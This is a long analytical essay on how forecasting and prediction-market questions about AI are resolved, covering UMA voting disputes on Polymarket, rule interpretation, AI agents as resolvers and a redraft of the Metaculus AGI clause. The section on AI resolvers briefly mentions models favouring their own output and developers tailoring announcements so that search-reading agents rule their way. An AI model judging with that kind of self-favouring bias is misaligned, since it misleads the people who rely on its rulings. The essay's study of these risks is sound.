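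The designers expect the truth to win because it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Such a natural meeting place is now called a Schelling point. If the question is who won an election, the real winner is the obvious choice. But a false answer would be just as safe for voters if they all expected each other to choose it.

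UMA penalises token holders who vote with the minority on disputed facts, so a voter with an unpopular but correct opinion has a financial reason to keep it to themselves. It doesn't penalise the minority in votes about running the project itself, so that holders can vote according to their personal opinions.

The penalty is also too small to deter someone with a large bet. A voter with $100,000 in tokens risks $100 by voting wrongly. UMA argues that the real protection is the token's price, which would collapse if people stopped trusting the votes, and voters can't withdraw their stake for a week. This argument is better, but it works best for large holders. A voter with $10,000 in tokens and $50,000 that depends on a false ruling would profit from that ruling even if the tokens became worthless. And if other people's votes will decide the matter anyway, one small voter's choice won't affect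 the price.

According to UMA's FAQs, an attacker would need 65% of all tokens, but its voting rule requires 65% of *staked* tokens, which may be fewer. Blocking a ruling takes fewer tokens still. UMA reported in a forum proposal that on average 92% of staked tokens were voted in 2025. At that turnout, a group with a little over 27% of staked tokens could stop the rest from reaching 65%. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that the vote then moves to another round, and that UMA can drop it after several failed rounds. In the forum proposal, UMA accepted that the 65% threshold would leave more votes unresolved, but argued that this would push people to write clearer questions.

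Some voters also have a financial stake in the disputes they decide. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held over half the votes in most disputes. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. During an $85 million dispute over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May 2026, the analyst Eric Conner accused large holders of using ambiguous rules to rescue their own bets, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*.

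The Journal's figures show that voters often have a motive to cheat, but not how often they cheat. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, had conceded that the process was "messy". The low rate is reassuring for someone with small bets on many markets, but less so for anyone interested in AGI, because easy questions about football scores and bitcoin prices bring the average down.

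### A mineral deal and a suit

In February 2025, Ukraine and the United States appeared to have agreed on a deal over Ukrainian minerals. UMA's voters decided that this wasn't a full agreement, and the apparent deal then collapsed. Yes holders tried again in March. According to Astral Codex Ten, they waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office and few voters were paying attention, then argued that the February agreement had counted.

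Two minutes before the vote ended, a Polymarket employee recommended No. Voters almost always follow such a recommendation, since each expects the others to follow it, but this one came too late for them to change their votes. When Polymarket saw that Yes was going to win, it changed its recommendation to Yes. The final vote was 99% for Yes on a market worth about $7 million, although no deal existed.

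That 99% is a good measure of how well the voters predicted one another, but it is not evidence about the minerals question itself. Polymarket admitted that the ruling was premature but refused refunds. It had given refunds in 2024, after UMA's voters ruled that Donald Trump's son Barron wasn't involved in creating a cryptocurrency called DJT. According to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA’s resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*, Polymarket publicly declared that the voters were wrong before it refunded traders.

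The dispute over Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes was harder to settle, because people agreed on what he wore but not on whether it was a suit. Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, who had dressed in military style since the Russian invasion, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. A menswear writer told WIRED that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but most people wouldn't think of it as one. The voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit, but news organisations had since begun to call his clothes a suit.

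After nine days of disputes, the answer changed from Yes to No. Traders had exchanged $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days, when the market should already have been settled, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. So about $138 million of the trading came after everybody had seen the photographs, from traders who were betting on how UMA's voters would rule. All UMA tokens together were then worth only about $95 million. That makes UMA's economic defence look weak for a market of that size, though it doesn't show that anyone bought the result.

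### The DeepSeek preview

On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model. Polymarket had a market on the date of DeepSeek's next major release, and Coinlive reported that traders had three rounds of UMA disputes over whether the preview counted.

Struct's *Will DeepSeek V4 be released on or prior to April 24 2026* gives the full rule. It required a major new version, "clearly positioned as a successor to DeepSeek-V3", that the public could use, at least in an open beta. It excluded several kinds of model. The list ended with experimental and preview releases, with "V4-Preview" as an example, followed by the words "that are not positioned as the new V flagship model".

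The case for No is that DeepSeek released a V4 preview, and the rule gives "V4-Preview" as an example of a release that doesn't qualify. A trader who had read the rule carefully would have had good reason to buy No.

The case for Yes depends on the words that follow, which can be read as excluding only previews that DeepSeek doesn't present as its new flagship. A preview of the flagship itself would then qualify. The rule also accepts an open beta, which is by definition unfinished, so it would be odd to reject an unfinished flagship only because it is called a preview.

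The Yes side almost certainly won, because the last recorded buyers paid 99.9 cents a share. The sums were small, as 76 traders exchanged about $38,000 on the contract for that date.

The list of exclusions was probably meant to prevent this argument. Accrue's *DeepSeek V4 released by March 31* has similar wording, apparently without the list, and under that wording the preview would have had a fairly clear case for resolving Yes. The list excluded side products such as "V4-Lite", but it also gave No holders their best argument.

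Traders on Manifold had a related dispute in *When will Deepseek V4 be released?*. One had bet that an updated model with a longer context (the amount of text it can take in at once) would satisfy the written criteria. Another called this too literal. He pointed out that companies often offer the same model with different context lengths, and that by the same logic DeepSeek's routine updates to its older models would have counted as new ones. He thought everyone understood that the market was about the next major version.

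### The letter of the rule or its purpose

The trader who wanted to follow the spirit of the question had a good point about that market, but a question's purpose is hard to establish. Everyone can read the text before betting, but they can't be sure what its author intended, and after the event each side tends to remember the purpose that suits its bet. A resolver who follows the text protects the people who read it carefully before betting. This is also Metaculus's main argument for sticking to a reasonable reading of the criteria.

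A strict rule can work well even when it has little to do with the question's purpose. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives the rule for a market on which company would lead a public leaderboard at noon on 31 December 2025. In a tie, the company whose name came first alphabetically would win, so Google would beat xAI. Both sides knew this rule, so traders could allow for it in the price.

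The best argument for following a question's purpose is that most people who use a forecast never read its rules. Someone who sees "70% chance of AGI by 2031" in a newspaper is relying on the title. If the ruling depends on a technicality, traders will price the technicality, and the forecast becomes less useful to everyone else. When the US military captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket's market on whether the US would invade resolved No. Its rule defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and a raid to seize one man arguably wasn't that. The ruling fits the definition, but it would have surprised anyone using the price to judge the risk of a military attack.

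Question writers can't foresee every case. A rule written in 2020 might require a model to answer "without access to the internet" so that it can't look up the answers. A 2026 model that runs on a remote server and has no search tool uses the internet only to receive questions and send answers, so it still can't look anything up. A resolver who rejected it would be following the rule's wording but not its purpose.

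I think the resolver should follow the text when it has one reasonable reading, even if the result is annoying. When it has two, the resolver should prefer the one that fits the question's evident purpose. By that standard, Yes was a defensible ruling for DeepSeek, because the disputed sentence could be read either way and the rest of the rule was about when the public could use the next flagship. Polymarket's Olympiad market was different, because the text named two sources that hadn't awarded anything. If two careful readers would still disagree, a platform that can leave a question unscored should do so. A real-money market has to pay somebody, which is why Polymarket has the 50–50 option.

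### When the evidence changes

A ruling that was reasonable when it was made can look wrong later. Kalshi ran a market on how many people would watch the 2025 Oscars and promised to resolve it when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published one within minutes of the ceremony, without describing it as preliminary, and reported a higher number the next day. Kalshi kept its ruling based on the first figure, which annoyed traders who had been right about the size of the audience.

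Claims about AI are at least as likely to change. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts a day after posting them, and its claim about the Erdős problems lasted only a few days. A short wait would have caught both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 announcements are false, that outsiders expose six of those within a week, and that they expose nine within three months:

| When the resolver rules | Claims still standing | False ones among them | Chance that a Yes is wrong |
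|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| After a week | 94 | 4 | 4.3% |
| After three months | 91 | 1 | 1.1% |

The first week of waiting removes more than half of the errors and has little downside. The rest of the wait is harder to justify if forecasters want quick feedback or traders have money tied up. Waiting also doesn't help much with a claim that nobody outside the company can test. If only one false claim in ten ever comes to light, a resolver who waits for years will still be wrong about 9% of the time.

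A provisional ruling avoids some of this trade-off. Metaculus allows a question to resolve on initial results, such as those of an election, and then change if the final results differ. For example, an AI question could resolve Yes on a developer's announcement and switch to No if an independent test within 90 days gave a score below the threshold. Forecasters would get early feedback and know in advance what could overturn the ruling.

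Without such a provision, it is less clear when a ruling should be reversed. Metaculus's policy covers resolutions that were in error "given the information available at the time". That plainly includes a resolution made by an administrator who overlooked a published correction, but less plainly one based on a company's test results that nobody could then have known were false. Metaculus could still decide to change the answer, and I think it should if the question is about what a system can do, because the error is the same whoever was to blame for it. Later evidence about the system is irrelevant to a question about what a company would *announce*.

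A ruling is much easier to reverse when points are at stake than when money is. Metaculus can quickly recalculate everyone's scores. On Polymarket, winners can redeem their shares for a dollar each once a market resolves, and some are anonymous and will never return the money. Polymarket can then correct a mistake only by paying the other side itself, as it did in the Barron Trump case. Real-money markets therefore have more reason to wait before ruling than play-money or scoring sites, which can rule early and fix mistakes later.

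### AI systems as resolvers

Language models can already do much of a resolver's routine work. In the most detailed test, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, then had other agents resolve them in January 2026 (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026).

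Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled on each question. Two had the same instructions and one had different ones. If they didn't all agree, a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided the question. The three disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When two of them agreed, the fourth agent sided with them 74% of the time.

An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The agents had given one false Yes and one false No, and had ruled on two questions that they should have annulled. After adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct ruling to the sample, Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at 5 out of 102, or 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. At that rate, about 73 of the full set of 1,499 questions would have wrong rulings. Even with AI assistance, a person needed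 an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

The agents' mistakes had a pattern:

- **They rarely annulled anything.** The expert found three questions that deserved it, and the agents caught one. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499.
- **They struggled with databases.** Most current agents had trouble with search forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDF documents.
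- **They took silence as proof.** Gemini's agents got a question about new US sanctions on Venezuela wrong because they found no report of them. If the United States attacked Greenland, everyone would hear about it, but a new entry on a sanctions list can easily go unreported.
- **They trusted what they found.** Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. For one question about a government web page, it simply looked at the current version and its "last updated" date. Opus either found archived copies from the right period or recognised that it couldn't verify the answer.

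The 4.9% figure probably makes the method look more reliable than it would be for questions about AI capabilities. Automatic checks removed most of the 14,073 questions the agents first wrote, including any that didn't look "very certainly" resolvable by an agent. None of the twelve topics the researchers identified in the remaining set was AI. The checks would probably have removed a question about whether a robot's assembly of a model car was "satisfactory".

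In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) set a tougher test, giving five models 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed at least once. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final resolution in 89.6% of them, and the weakest in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with the final resolution, even where that resolution was wrong. A model that correctly said Ukraine had no mineral deal would have been marked wrong because the market resolved the other way. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the final decision, but searches could still return later articles, so some of the agreement may come from models that had read the answer.

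When the same models predicted from a market's rules whether traders would later dispute its resolution, the best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports, and that unclear wording isn't decisive. But the models would also score this low if wording mattered a lot and they were bad at spotting problems with it. The DeepSeek market looks like an example of a problem that was hard to spot, since its exclusion of previews seemed harmless until the company released one.

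An AI resolver can also have a conflict of interest. If an exchange used Claude as its referee, Claude might have to rule on whether its developer, Anthropic, had achieved AGI, or whether OpenAI had done so first. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that Claude might not be neutral even without a financial stake.

FutureSearch's design wouldn't catch that sort of bias. Suppose the question is whether Google's newest model passed a test, and the three Gemini agents share a slight tendency to say that it did. They will agree, and the Claude agent will never see the case because it votes only when they disagree. A platform could instead start with models from three different developers and exclude any model whose developer the question concerns. Competitors' models would still be judging, so it would help to publish the agents' reasoning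 and let a person hear appeals. That person should also check which web pages the agents relied on, because a developer that knows an AI will read its announcement can tailor the text to it, which is easy if the agent relies on search snippets.

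## How should such a rule be read by forecasters and written by question authors?

Forecasters earn their points or money by predicting the ruling, whether an administrator, a crowd of token holders or an AI agent makes it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI system able to do some task will exist by the deadline. If one does, the forecaster expects a Yes only 70% of the time, because the developer may not announce it and the test may never be run. If none does, the forecaster expects a mistaken Yes 10% of the time. The chance of a Yes is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%.

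The forecaster should therefore enter 46%, even though they believe the capability is more likely than not. Entering 60% would lower their Metaculus baseline score by about six points on average.

After a Yes, the probability that the capability exists would be 0.42/0.46, or 91%. After a No, it would still be 33%, because 18 of every 54 No rulings would come from cases in which nobody recognised a capable system. In the table, the forecaster's belief stays at 60% and only the method of resolution changes.

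| How the question gets resolved | Yes if the capability exists | Yes if it doesn't | Right forecast | Exists, after a Yes | Exists, after a No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70% | 10% | 46% | 91% | 33% |
| Developers keep quiet and few people test | 40% | 10% | 28% | 86% | 50% |
| The resolver accepts almost any claim | 95% | 30% | 69% | 83% | 10% |
| Only an outside test counts | 50% | 1% | 30% | 99% | 43% |

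So the same belief about AI can justify forecasts from 28% to 69%. A forecast can also rise without any progress in AI, for instance because a secretive company has started publishing its results.

A reader who sees only the forecast has to work backwards to the chance that the capability exists. If *h* is the chance of a Yes when the capability exists, *f* the chance of a Yes when it doesn't, and *r* the forecast, the implied chance of the capability is (*r* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*). With the figures in the example, a forecast of 20% implies about 17%. Even certainty about the capability would justify a forecast of only 70%, so a market price of 80% implies that traders expect a more generous resolver.

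The Millennium Prize Problems show how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on the resolution rule. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the problems that year. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The 5% forecast would be very poor if the proof were enough to resolve the question, but could be good if the question required the Clay Mathematics Institute to award a prize.

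### Capability, announcement and ruling

When a question asks for a date, delay matters as much as error. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is equally likely to appear at any time from 2027 through 2036. The public hears about it a year later, and the ruling takes another six months.

| Event | Median date | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | End of 2031 | 40% |
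| The public hears about it | End of 2032 | 30% |
| The resolver rules | Mid-2033 | 25% |

All of these figures describe the same expectation about AI. The second row applies to the Metaculus general-AI question, and the last row applies to a market that requires a ruling before its deadline. If the public had heard nothing by the end of 2030, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that the system already existed.

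Forecasters often can't tell from a question's title which event they are dating. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart. For AGI the gap could be decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

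### When several routes lead to Yes

The Metaculus clause accepts a demonstration, a developer statement or a panel vote. Suppose a system can't do the tasks, and the chance of wrongly accepting it is 5% by demonstration, 10% by statement and 10% by panel. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the system fails all three routes is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. The chance of a false Yes is therefore about 23%, more than twice that of any single route.

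An author could instead require a Yes from all three routes. The chance of a false Yes would fall to 0.05%, but false Noes would become more common. The routes might, for example, miss a capable system 40%, 30% and 20% of the time, mostly because nobody organises a test or the developer stays silent.

| Rule | Accepts an incapable system | Misses a capable one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one route is enough | 23% | 2% |
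| Any two must agree | 2% | 21% |
| All three must agree | 0.05% | 66% |

Requiring two routes is a weaker compromise than it looks, because the routes aren't fully independent. A panel may rely on the same evidence as the developer's statement. If the routes' mistakes overlapped completely, accepting any one route would give a false Yes 10% of the time, and requiring all three would still give one 5% of the time, a hundred times the figure in the table. An author who adds a second check should make sure it uses different evidence.

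On an open-ended question, the 23% also applies separately to each system that someone puts forward. If three incapable systems come before a capable one, there is a 54% chance that one of them ends the question early.

For a timeline forecast, a false Yes is the worse error because it ends the question for good and records a date that is too early, whereas a later ruling can still correct a false No. For a payout, either error pays the same dollar to the wrong person. In the first example, the ruling is wrong in 22% of cases (18% false Noes and 4% false Yeses), so a trader would mostly want to know which error is more common and buy accordingly.

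The right trigger for a policy depends on how harmful it is to act too early compared with too late. Suppose a government could introduce security rules when a capability arrives, and introducing them too late would do nine times as much harm as introducing them needlessly. It should act once the chance of the capability passes 10%. In the first example that chance is 33% even after a No, so the government should act whatever the ruling is, and the question is useless as a trigger. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the government should act above 50%, and its decision would depend on the ruling.

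### Do forecasters read the fine print?

Nobody appears to have surveyed Metaculus's forecasters to find out how many read the criteria. It would be easy to test this directly by showing two random groups the same title with different rules and seeing whether their forecasts differ.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, scored 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets for specificity, giving points for a named source, a date and a number. Half of the markets with the lowest score attracted at least $1,000 in trading, compared with 83% of those with the highest. That suggests traders prefer clear rules. But a market's topic predicted trading volume far better than its wording did, so many traders may choose a market for its subject and read the rule later, if at all.

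Careful readers can still get the ruling wrong. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market about US action in Iran with a deadline of 30 April. Traders broadly agreed that an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter didn't meet the criteria, and the price of Yes fell almost to zero. People who bought No lost their money because they had misjudged how the rule would be applied. A statistical test of trading skill classed them as unskilled, although they had responded sensibly to public information about an ambiguous rule.

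People who quote forecasts have less reason than traders to study the rules. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a widely read guide from a careers charity, reported Metaculus's forecast in February 2026 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It mentioned that the definition has four conditions and referred readers to Metaculus for details. TechBullion, a technology news site, gave the same two figures as the chance of "AGI arriving", then said that prediction markets "tell a similar story" and cited Kalshi's 40% for OpenAI by 2030. But Kalshi's market is about what OpenAI announces, not what its systems can do. The 2033 figure is also out of date, since Metaculus's estimate had moved to April 2030 by early December.

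Some resolution rules make forecasts especially easy to misquote. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Shortening this to "a 1% chance of AGI by 2030" would be misleading, because Bostrom might disagree with most other people about whether AGI exists, or decline to comment.

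### Similar titles, different forecasts

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), compares several forecasts that use the term AGI. One of them, the last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, reads only "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and when a prediction has several conditions, he counts all of them rather than the easiest. This prediction has no conditions, so it is hard to see how he will grade it.

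According to Lee, LEAP, the expert panel whose forecasts appeared earlier, defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. But the panel forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Date of forecast | Question | What would settle it | Forecast |
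|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Metaculus, general AI | Any of the clause's three routes | Median October 2033 |
| 13 October 2025 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four easier tasks | Median August 2027 |
| 13 October 2025 | Metaculus, a major lab claims AGI in 2025 | A lab's claim | 1% |
| January 2026 | Kalshi, OpenAI and AGI | OpenAI's announcement before 2030 | 40% |
| April 2026 | Manifold's copy of the general-AI question | The same routes, with a stricter exam | Expected date 2036 |
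| June 2026 | LEAP, AGI | Agreement of more than half the panel | Median 2050 |
| October 2026 | *State of AI Report* | Nothing specified | 2027 |

The October 2025 forecasts on Metaculus are the cleanest comparison because they come from one site on one day. The median forecast was about six years earlier for the easier set of tasks.

Comparisons between sites are harder to interpret. *Forecasting AGI*, a forum post, suggested that different criteria might explain why Manifold and Metaculus disagreed about AGI. That is plausible, but criteria aren't the only cause. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general-AI question has almost the same rule, yet in April 2026 it pointed to 2036, about three years later than Metaculus. Few people had traded on it, and Manifold shows an average date, which a small chance of a very late arrival can make years later. Some of the 17-year gap between the Metaculus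 and LEAP forecasts in June must also come from different people and methods.

Wording can affect forecasts even when the definitions should agree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this partly to the time that deployment takes. But a machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job too, so deployment alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

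The same review argues that Metaculus's criteria "set a lower bar than many common definitions" of AGI, which makes its dates too early for anyone interested in those definitions. This is probably right about the exams and programming problems, which are short and are weak evidence of whether a system could do a job for a month. It is less clearly right about the model car, because a system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot would have enormous effects and still fail the Metaculus test. In April 2026, a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would find it absurd to call the system that met Metaculus's criteria AGI.

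### Redrafting the Metaculus clause

The clause conflicts with Metaculus's advice in several places. Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to leave resolution to the administrators, but the clause puts the author on the panel. Under the same guidelines, a title should match its rule. This title refers to a system being "devised, tested, and publicly announced", yet a developer's statement can resolve the question without any test. Metaculus's *Question Approval Checklist* warns against rules that depend on somebody saying particular words, because public figures under pressure choose vague ones. Greg Brockman's "AGI era" is an example of such vague wording.

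The redraft below keeps the four tasks but replaces the rules for deciding whether a system can do them. It would have to be a new question, because Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question after forecasting has begun.

1. This question asks when the public first learned of a single AI system that can do all four tasks. If a provision has two reasonable readings, the resolver uses the one closer to this purpose.
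2. A developer's statement that a named system can do all four tasks opens a review. So does a public demonstration or a request from two panel members. None of these resolves the question.
3. Epoch AI runs the exam and programming tests. The UK AI Security Institute runs the conversation and model-car tests. If either declines, the panel appoints a replacement. The developer may supply instructions and supporting software, which the evaluators describe in their results.
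4. If a test no longer exists, or the system has probably seen the answers, the panel names an equivalent before testing begins.
5. The evaluators publish their results within 180 days of the start of the review.
6. Metaculus appoints five panel members and three substitutes before forecasting opens. The question's author can't be one of them. Members vote once, on all four tasks together, within 30 days of the results, and publish their reasons. A Yes needs four votes.
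7. Evaluators and panel members disclose any bets on the question, and any income, shares or funding from AI developers in the past three years. Anyone with a tie to the developer under review or a direct competitor steps aside.
8. If the evaluators don't complete all four tests in time, the review closes and the question stays open. If no system has qualified by the end of 2050, the question resolves as "after 2050".
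9. The answer is the first day by which public reports, whoever published them, had covered all four of the system's abilities.
10. For a year after a Yes, evidence of human help, leaked answers or a substituted model sends the case back to the panel. The Yes stands only if four members still support it.

*Systematizing Epistemics*, a forum post on resolving forecasts, says that intent should guide the ruling when the text is ambiguous, and the statement of purpose follows this principle. Naming the evaluators limits the resolver's freedom to choose a convenient result. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI traders, excluded a market on AI rankings because leaderboards can disagree on the same day, which lets the market's operator decide the outcome by choosing which leaderboard to use.

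Appointing a panel in advance avoids a problem described in Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, which arose in a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. When the bet was nearly due, it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to define them when both sides already knew which definitions would help them. The 2050 limit replaces the live question's closing date of 24 December 2199, which its current forecasters are unlikely to live to see.

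Under the redraft, a Yes requires both an outside test and a panel vote. With the earlier error rates of 5% and 10%, a false Yes would occur 0.5% of the time if the errors were independent and 5% of the time if the panel followed the test. Under the original clause, the false Yes rate could be as high as 23%.

### An overclaimed system and a hidden one

Suppose a company called Halden announces in March 2029 that its Atlas model can do all four tasks. It reports scores of 93% on the exam and 92% on the programming problems, and releases a transcript of a two-hour conversation and a video of a robot building the car. Under the original clause, the administrators could find this credible and resolve the question to March 2029.

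Under the redraft, the announcement opens a review. Epoch AI confirms the exam score but measures 78% on the programming problems. Halden had counted the better of two answers, and the criteria allow only one. The robot builds the kit from the film but can't build a similar one from another manufacturer. The panel votes No, and the question stays open. If Halden had refused to let anyone test Atlas, the review would have closed in September with the same result.

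Epoch AI's lower score might have come from a poor set-up, in which case Halden deserves another chance. The redraft lets Halden supply its own software but doesn't require a second run if the first goes wrong. An eleventh provision could allow one repeat within the 180 days.

Suppose a second company, Corvane, has a system in January 2029 that can do all four tasks but uses it only for its own research. In June a newspaper reports that the model is very good at programming. Two panel members request a review, Corvane refuses access, and the review closes in December without a result. In April 2031 Corvane publishes a full description and gives the evaluators access. The system passes, and the question resolves to April 2031 rather than June 2029, because the newspaper report covered only one of the four tasks.

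Under the redraft, the question resolves 27 months after the system became capable. The original clause would have been no faster while Corvane stayed silent, unless its panel had guessed. But if Corvane had truthfully announced in 2030 that its system could do everything, while refusing outside access for security reasons, the original could have resolved Yes at once, whereas the redraft would still have required a test. If Corvane had then deleted the model, no test would ever have been possible, and the redraft would have permanently missed a capable system. The evaluators could reduce this risk by testing at Corvane's offices and publishing only whether the system passed.

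### What the redraft costs

A ruling could take seven months, and forecasters would wait another year to be sure of it. The conversation test alone would take 12 hours of judges' time if three judges each spent two hours with the system and two with a person. Someone would also have to pay for the robot. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but it makes exceptions for important ones, so this procedure makes sense for perhaps a few questions.

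More reviews would end without an answer. In the earlier figures, the outside test misses 40% of capable systems and the panel misses 20%, so together they would miss 52% on the first attempt. On a question with a deadline, a capable system would therefore get a false No about half the time, so the question's author should probably ask for fewer votes or a cheaper test. Unresolved questions are already fairly common. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

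The redraft is also longer than the original, and complicated rules tend to be disputed more often. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that formal disputes affected 0.31% of the Polymarket markets whose dispute history they could see. The rate was 0.08% for markets that used an automatic price feed and 1.64% for those that depended on whether somebody mentioned a keyword. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with any clause about unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of those with none, probably because question authors add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with these clauses, fuller coverage was associated with fewer disputes. These are correlations, but they suggest that question authors should cover unusual cases thoroughly and in short sentences.

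An author without the money for evaluators and a panel can still get much of the benefit by asking two questions about the same four tasks: whether a developer will state by the end of 2030 that its system can do them, and whether an outside evaluator will confirm such a statement by then. If forecasters put the chance of a statement at 46% and the chance of a statement that is also confirmed at 30%, they expect a 16% chance of a claim that nobody outside the company has confirmed by the deadline. The single question on Metaculus combines these possibilities in one date.
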